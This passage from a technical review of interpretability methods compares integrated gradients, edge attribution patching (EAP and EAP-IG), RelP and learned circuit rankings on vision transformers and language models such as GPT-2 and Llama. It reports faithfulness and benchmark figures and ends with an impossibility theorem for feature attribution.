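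Yuan and colleagues ran that control, and it provides the cleanest evidence here of what averaging gradients adds. Replacing the average with one gradient worsened the deletion score by 0.89 points, while dropping the random walk that the method uses to combine layers worsened it by 2.84. The test may somewhat overstate the benefit of integration, because it blacks out pixels and the integration path also starts from a black image.

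Both methods do well compared with others. For the class the model predicts, Barkan and colleagues report 12.89 and 12.25 for their two versions, compared with 14.20 for Transformer Attribution, an earlier method that passes relevance scores backward through the network. Yuan and colleagues measured 14.23 for Transformer Attribution, which suggests that the two studies' numbers are roughly comparable. Their own method scored 12.77 when they stopped the random walk before the lowest four layers, a setting they chose by its results on these tests. On a larger vision transformer with 24 layers, their method scored 15.39 and Transformer Attribution scored 19.37. They compared integration with a single gradient only on the base model, so it isn't clear that integration helps as much on the larger one.

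Small differences in deletion score deserve some caution because a map's resolution affects the score. On a convolutional network, Barkan and colleagues' method did better on deletion with the second-to-last layer (10.32) than with the last (12.82). The earlier layer has a finer grid, so deletion removes a tighter group of pixels. On the insertion test, which adds pixels back and gives a higher score when the model's output rises faster, the earlier layer did worse (46.82 against 48.05).

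In *Beyond Intuition*, Chen et al. (2023) apply IG to the last attention map and report clear improvements over existing methods on BERT, on vision transformers including a large one, and on CLIP, which matches images with text. The benchmark *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) compares 13 methods on vision transformers and convolutional networks. It includes IG in its usual form, with a path over the image, and puts attention-based methods in a separate family.

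Walker, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Explaining ViTs Using Information Flow* that transition matrices alone can't explain vision transformers accurately. Yuan and colleagues' results are consistent with this. In their tests, attention rollout, an older method that multiplies attention matrices without using gradients, had a deletion score of 16.57 (lower is better). Their random walk scored 13.96 with a single gradient and 13.07 with an average of 20. Rollout and the random walk also differ in other details, but most of the improvement seems to come from using a gradient at all.

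## Comparison with causal interventions in language models

Most removal experiments on BERT set a head's output to zero. Researchers who study language models more often replace a component's activation with its value on a second prompt, and treat the resulting change in the output as the component's effect. They use IG to estimate this effect with less compute, so they can compare its scores with the measured effect.

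### Activation patching and attribution patching

Activation patching uses a clean prompt and a corrupted prompt with different correct continuations, such as "The keys on the cabinet" ("are") and "The key on the cabinet" ("is"). It first runs the model on both prompts and stores the activations. It then reruns the clean prompt with one component's activation replaced by its value from the corrupted run, recomputes everything downstream, and measures how far the model's output shifts from "are" toward "is".

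The patched component can be a head, an MLP or an edge between two of them. Each head and MLP reads from the residual stream, so its input is the sum of the outputs of all earlier components. Patching the edge from u to v replaces u's output only in v's input, and every other component still receives u's clean output. Hanna and colleagues give a total of 32,491 edges for GPT-2 small, which is the exact count if each head has separate inputs for its queries, keys and values. Testing every edge takes one forward pass per edge for each pair of prompts.

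Attribution patching estimates all these effects from one gradient. Its edge version, edge attribution patching (EAP), which Hanna and colleagues credit to Neel Nanda, estimates the change in a loss L as

(z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥL

where zᵤ and z′ᵤ are u's outputs on the clean and corrupted prompts, and ∇ᵥL is the gradient with respect to v's input on the clean prompt. Two forward passes and one backward pass score every edge.

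In the two-token toy model, the output is (1 + o)², where the head's output o is 1.4 on the clean prompt. Suppose o is 0.4 on the corrupted prompt, so it falls by 1. Patching in the corrupted value lowers the model's output from 5.76 to 1.96, a fall of 3.80. Attribution patching uses the slope at the clean prompt, 4.8, and so estimates a fall of 4.80. IG uses the average slope between o = 0.4 and o = 1.4, which is 3.8, and gives the exact fall because only one component changes.

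Patching experiments score heads, MLPs and edges, not single attention weights. AttAttr in effect scores a head's output and then divides that score among the tokens the head reads from. The patching experiments test only the output's score, not how it is divided. AttAttr also takes the attention pattern as given, so it has no counterpart to edges into queries and keys.

The baselines differ too. Hanna and colleagues cite a warning that zeroing even an unimportant component can break a model. Using activations from a corrupted prompt as the baseline avoids this problem, but it hides the effect of whatever the original and corrupted prompts have in common.

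### Edge attribution patching with IG

Hanna and colleagues' method, edge attribution patching with IG (EAP-IG), is the edge version of IG-inputs, so it averages the gradient over blends of the two prompts. Unlike EAP, it works with Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence as the loss, so researchers don't have to list the right and wrong answers for each task.

EAP fails with this loss because the gradient of the divergence is zero on the unaltered clean prompt. The derivative with respect to a token's logit is q − p, where p is the token's normal probability and q is its probability after a change, and the two are equal when nothing has changed. Suppose the model normally gives "are" a probability of 0.9 and "is" 0.1, but gives them 0.7 and 0.3 on a blend of the prompts. The derivatives there are −0.2 and 0.2, so the gradient is usable.

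To turn scores into a circuit, Hanna and colleagues work backwards from the model's output. At each step they add the edge with the largest absolute score among those leading into a component already in the circuit. They then delete components with no incoming edges, which would receive only corrupted input. To test the circuit, they run the clean prompt with corrupted activations on every edge outside it and compute

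faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′)

Here m is the circuit's performance on the task, b is the full model's performance on clean prompts, and b′ is its performance on corrupted prompts. On the task of naming who receives something, performance is the difference between two names' logits. The full model's b is 3.80 and its b′ is 0.03, so a faithfulness of 0.6 means a logit difference of about 2.3. The goal was a faithfulness of at least 0.85 with 1 to 2 per cent of the edges.

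| Task for GPT-2 small | Change in the corrupted prompt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Name the person who receives something | A third name replaces the giver's second mention | EAP and EAP-IG level off near 0.6, while activation patching exceeds 0.8 |
| Continue with "she" or "he" after a profession | "Man" or "woman" replaces the profession | Both trail activation patching up to 500 edges but still exceed 0.8 |
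| Give an end year later than the start year | The start year ends in 01 | EAP-IG leads EAP by about 0.1 in small circuits |
| Name the country of a capital | Another capital | EAP-IG leads by at least 0.2 at every size |
| Choose a verb that agrees with the subject | The subject changes number | EAP's circuits fail completely below 1,000 edges |
| Name the category of an object | An object from another category | With 2,000 edges, EAP-IG with KL is fully faithful and EAP is about halfway |

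On the first task, the gap to activation patching appeared when the loss was the logit difference but not when it was KL divergence, so the choice of loss can matter more than integration.

EAP's failure on verb agreement came largely from one edge, which carries the input embeddings to the first MLP. Unlike the other methods, EAP did not give this edge a high score, and its circuits contained many heads with no incoming edges. The procedure deleted these heads, which left the circuits empty at 100 and 200 edges. A few badly ranked edges can therefore reduce faithfulness to zero, even if the other scores are reasonable.

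On the category task, EAP-IG with KL did better than activation patching, the method it approximates. Hanna and colleagues caution that this may be because the EAP-IG circuit left out heads that hurt performance. Redundancy may also explain the result. Activation patching tests each edge alone, but redundant edges change together on EAP-IG's blended prompts, so each can receive part of the attribution.

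The results also held on GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) and Pythia-2.8B, using 100 examples per task. Wherever the methods differed noticeably, EAP-IG produced the more faithful circuits. Hanna and colleagues did not run activation patching on these models because it required too much compute.

### Better circuits without better estimates

The evidence is mixed on whether EAP-IG finds better circuits because it estimates the effect of patching more accurately. EAP-IG's scores had a Pearson correlation above 0.8 with the true patching effects on every task, and EAP's correlation was always lower. But EAP-IG's average error was not consistently smaller, and the difference between the two methods' average errors was tiny compared with the errors themselves. When Hanna and colleagues compared the rankings of all the edges, EAP's was closer than EAP-IG's to that of activation patching.

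EAP-IG's ranking generally agreed better only among about the top 50 edges. This is consistent with its higher Pearson correlation, because large scores strongly influence that measure. A circuit contains only a small fraction of the edges, so errors in ordering the rest hardly affect the circuit.

Hanna and colleagues also compared different integration paths. Marks and colleagues' method, which interpolates activations, gave about equally faithful circuits. The library variant that moves every component at once did worse on every task except naming the recipient.

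The average of the clean and corrupted gradients did better than EAP-IG with two steps, although both use two gradients. This average is the trapezoidal rule with one step, whereas EAP-IG uses the right-endpoint rule, which never evaluates the gradient at the corrupted prompt. Part of the advantage may therefore come from the better integration rule.

The same experiments suggest caution when comparing important heads across tasks, as Hao and colleagues did for BERT. The circuits for naming categories and naming countries had a node overlap of 0.58 (shared components as a fraction of all components in either circuit). The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on the country task, but the country circuit reached only 0.2 on the category task. Similar sets of important heads therefore do not show that a model solves two tasks in the same way.

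### High scores and zero effects

*Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) used EAP-IG with five steps to study why language models express too much confidence in wrong answers. The model answers a question and then states its confidence as a number from 0 to 99. The clean prompt contains the model's wrong answer, and the corrupted prompt contains the correct one. The explained output is the average logit of six high numbers minus that of six low ones.

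The circuits passed the usual tests. In the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, keeping only the top edges preserved more than 85 per cent of the effect once the circuit was large enough. Removing the top 3,000 edges, less than 0.6 per cent of the total, eliminated 75 to 79 per cent of the logit gap.

Attribution and intervention agreed less on single components. In Llama-3.2-3B, several MLPs in the first five layers ranked among the top ten by attribution, but replacing their activations one at a time had no effect. Zhao and colleagues conclude that these MLPs relay information without driving the behaviour themselves. But they replaced activations only at the last token, which is the same in both prompts. The early MLPs may matter at the answer tokens, where the prompts differ, and this test would not detect that.

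The individual effects also did not sum to the joint effect. On one dataset, the separate effects of Qwen's top ten components summed to about 20.3, roughly twice the original logit gap of about 10. Replacing all ten together lowered the gap by 8.5. The earlier product of two attention weights showed the same kind of double counting.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller and colleagues published the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark in 2025 to compare methods of finding circuits on the same models and tasks. One of its scores measures how far a circuit's behaviour is from the full model's, averaged over circuit sizes:

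distance = ∫₀¹ |1 − faithfulness(k)| dk

where k is the fraction of edges kept. A perfect method scores 0, and circuits with a faithfulness of 0.9 at every size would score 0.1.

Arora and colleagues report these distances for Llama 3.1. They took the figures for existing methods from the benchmark's paper and added RelP, a method that replaces integration with fixed rules. ARC is a set of multiple-choice science questions.

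| Method | Recipient's name | Arithmetic | Multiple choice | ARC, easy | ARC, challenge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| EAP | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| EAP-IG, activations | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| RelP | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
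| Whole components, one gradient | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Whole components, IG | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.41 |

Integration did not improve edge scores here. The difference between 0.08 and 0.10 is too small to show that either gradient is better, but the clear gains that Hanna and colleagues found on GPT-2 small did not appear. Interpolating activations did much worse on the two ARC tasks, and the reason is not clear from the figures. For whole components, IG reduced the distance slightly, from 0.45 to 0.41. Scoring edges instead of whole components made a far larger difference than integration did.

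The comparison does not perfectly isolate the effect of integration. In Hanna and colleagues' version, one-step EAP-IG is the same as EAP because its only gradient comes from the clean prompt. Arora and colleagues note that the benchmark's one-step version takes the gradient at the corrupted prompt instead. They also report the best of several RelP variants, which gives RelP a small advantage.

### One gradient with fixed rules

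RelP uses one backward pass but changes how gradients flow through the nonlinear parts of the model. It treats the divisor in layer normalisation and the attention weights as constants. Llama's MLPs multiply pairs of numbers, and RelP halves the gradient through each multiplication because multiplying each input by its gradient would otherwise count the product twice. For 2 × 3, each factor would get a score of 6, for a total of 12.

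The earlier layer normalisation example, 3α/√(1 + 9α²), shows why these rules can replace integration. The output rises from 0 to 0.949 as α goes from 0 to 1, but the gradient at α = 1 is 0.095. With the divisor frozen at √10, the gradient is 3/√10 = 0.949, so a single gradient accounts for the whole rise. The rule also gives the attention output no negative score for diluting the residual stream, whereas IG gave it −0.68.

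Arora and colleagues prove that RelP's scores are complete when the baseline is zero. Completeness no longer follows when the baseline is a second prompt. For example, if the two factors in a product are 2 and 3 on the clean prompt and both 1 on the corrupted prompt, the product changes by 5, but RelP gives the factors scores of 1.5 and 2, which sum to 3.5.

Arora and colleagues compared RelP with IG-activations for choosing individual neurons in Llama 3.1 8B on subject–verb agreement. RelP reached nearly perfect faithfulness with about 200 MLP neurons. It did better than IG in almost all settings and used one backward pass instead of ten. One exception was the features of autoencoders trained on the residual stream, where RelP did not improve on IG.

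RelP could also score attention weights by multiplying each weight by its modified gradient. Unlike AttAttr's scores, these would not include a connection's effect on where later heads attend, because RelP freezes the later attention weights.

### Learning the ranking directly

Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, train the ranking instead of calculating it from a formula. Each component H has a learnable score s_H, which starts at zero. At every training step, the program picks a random number k of components to keep and gives each component a mask between 0 and 1:

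α_H = σ(s_H + c)

where σ is the logistic function and the program chooses c so that the masks add up to k. Each component's output becomes α_H times its current value plus 1 − α_H times its value on the corrupted prompt. The program measures how well the model still performs the task and adjusts the scores by gradient descent. Because k varies during training, one ranking serves for circuits of every size.

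The first training step turns out to be closely related to IG. All the scores are zero at that point, so with N components every mask equals t = k/N. Varying k therefore moves all the masks together along a straight line, from the corrupted run at t = 0 to the clean run at t = 1. Let g_H(t) be the gradient of the loss with respect to H's mask, and ḡ(t) its average over all components. The gradient with respect to the score s_H is

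t(1 − t) × (g_H(t) − ḡ(t))

The factor t(1 − t) is the slope of σ. The average appears because the masks must add up to k, so raising one lowers the others. Averaged over k, this gives approximately

⅙ × (IG_H − average IG), with IG_H = ∫₀¹ 6t(1 − t) g_H(t) dt

Subtracting the same average from every component leaves their order unchanged. So one step of ordinary gradient descent, averaged over the random choice of k, ranks the components in the same order as a weighted form of IG. The weight is 1.5 in the middle of the path and zero at both ends. On the layer normalisation curve, this weighting reduces the total from 0.949 to about 0.79, so the weighted form is not complete. Choosing k from a different distribution can make the weights equal, which recovers ordinary IG on the masks.

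This path differs from EAP-IG's because it mixes current and corrupted values in every component at once, like the library variant that did poorly in Hanna and colleagues' comparison. Training leaves this path as the scores separate. The program then measures each component's effect with the higher-ranked components mostly on and the lower-ranked ones mostly off, which is closer to how researchers test a finished circuit.

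According to the paper, the method ranked first on the benchmark's official leaderboard in September 2026, with an average score of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. The score is the area under the faithfulness curve, so higher is better, unlike the distances for Llama 3.1. Circuits that matched the full model at every size would score about 1, so a score of 5.6 means that these circuits favour the right answer much more strongly than the model does. They do so because the training goal was to make the logit difference as large as possible, not to match the model. Their average distance from the full model must therefore be at least about 4.6, far worse than that of a random order.

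Arora, Acharya and colleagues themselves point out two flaws in the score. A logit difference has no upper limit, so very high values at some circuit sizes can hide poor performance at others. The score also depends mostly on large circuits, since circuits with more than half of the components account for half of the area. Even a random ordering of components gets about 0.25 from these circuits, because faithfulness has to reach 1 once the circuit contains every component. The distances for Llama 3.1 also give large circuits most of the weight.

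They therefore propose another measure, compactness, which counts how often a circuit ranks the right answer above the corrupted one and gives small circuits more weight. On compactness, their method beat IG for some types of component and came close behind it for others. IG is thus much more competitive at finding small circuits that give the right answer than the leaderboard score suggests.

Their comparison of rankings is more encouraging for work on attention, because the rankings from the weaker gradient methods differed from the learned ranking mainly on MLPs and much less on heads. EAP's failure on verb agreement also involved an edge into an MLP.

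### An impossibility theorem

*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim, 2024) proves that complete and linear attribution methods, including IG, can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves near a given input. Linearity means that if the output is a sum of separate functions, one per variable, each variable gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

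These two properties leave a variable's score very little information in such a model. By linearity the score depends only on the variable's own function, and by completeness it equals the change in that function between the baseline and the input. Take a baseline of 0, an input of 1 and two possible functions:

- F(x) = x has a slope of 1 at the input.
- F(x) = 4x − 3x² has a slope of −2 at the input.

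Both outputs rise from 0 to 1, so x scores 1 in both cases. A small increase in x raises the first output and lowers the second, but no rule based on the score can distinguish the two cases.

The argument applies only to model classes flexible enough to include both kinds of function, as neural networks are, and to questions about small changes near the input, where the functions can differ without affecting the score. The theorem shows that attribution can fail in this way, but not that it usually does on trained models.

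For AttAttr, the theorem is a reason not to read a positive score as evidence that slightly more attention would raise the output. The plain gradient measures that effect directly, and it is 1 for the first function and −2 for the second. The score does match the effect of removing the component, which moves it all the way to the baseline and lowers both outputs by exactly 1. When several components lie on one path, completeness no longer guarantees this match for each component, a limitation already familiar from redundant heads.

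Arora, Acharya and colleagues give two reasons why the theorem does not apply to their method. The first is that its scores are neither complete nor linear. Adding the same number to every score leaves all the masks unchanged, so the sum of the scores has no meaning. The method therefore falls outside the theorem's assumptions, but this does little to solve the underlying problem, because adding a constant to every IG score also leaves the ranking unchanged.

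They consider the second reason more important, and it is more convincing. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend optimising directly for the task one cares about, and a learned ranking does this through its loss. The user still has to choose a loss that matches the question. Maximising the logit difference produced circuits that behave quite differently from the full model, so someone who wants a circuit that behaves like the full model would have to train for that.
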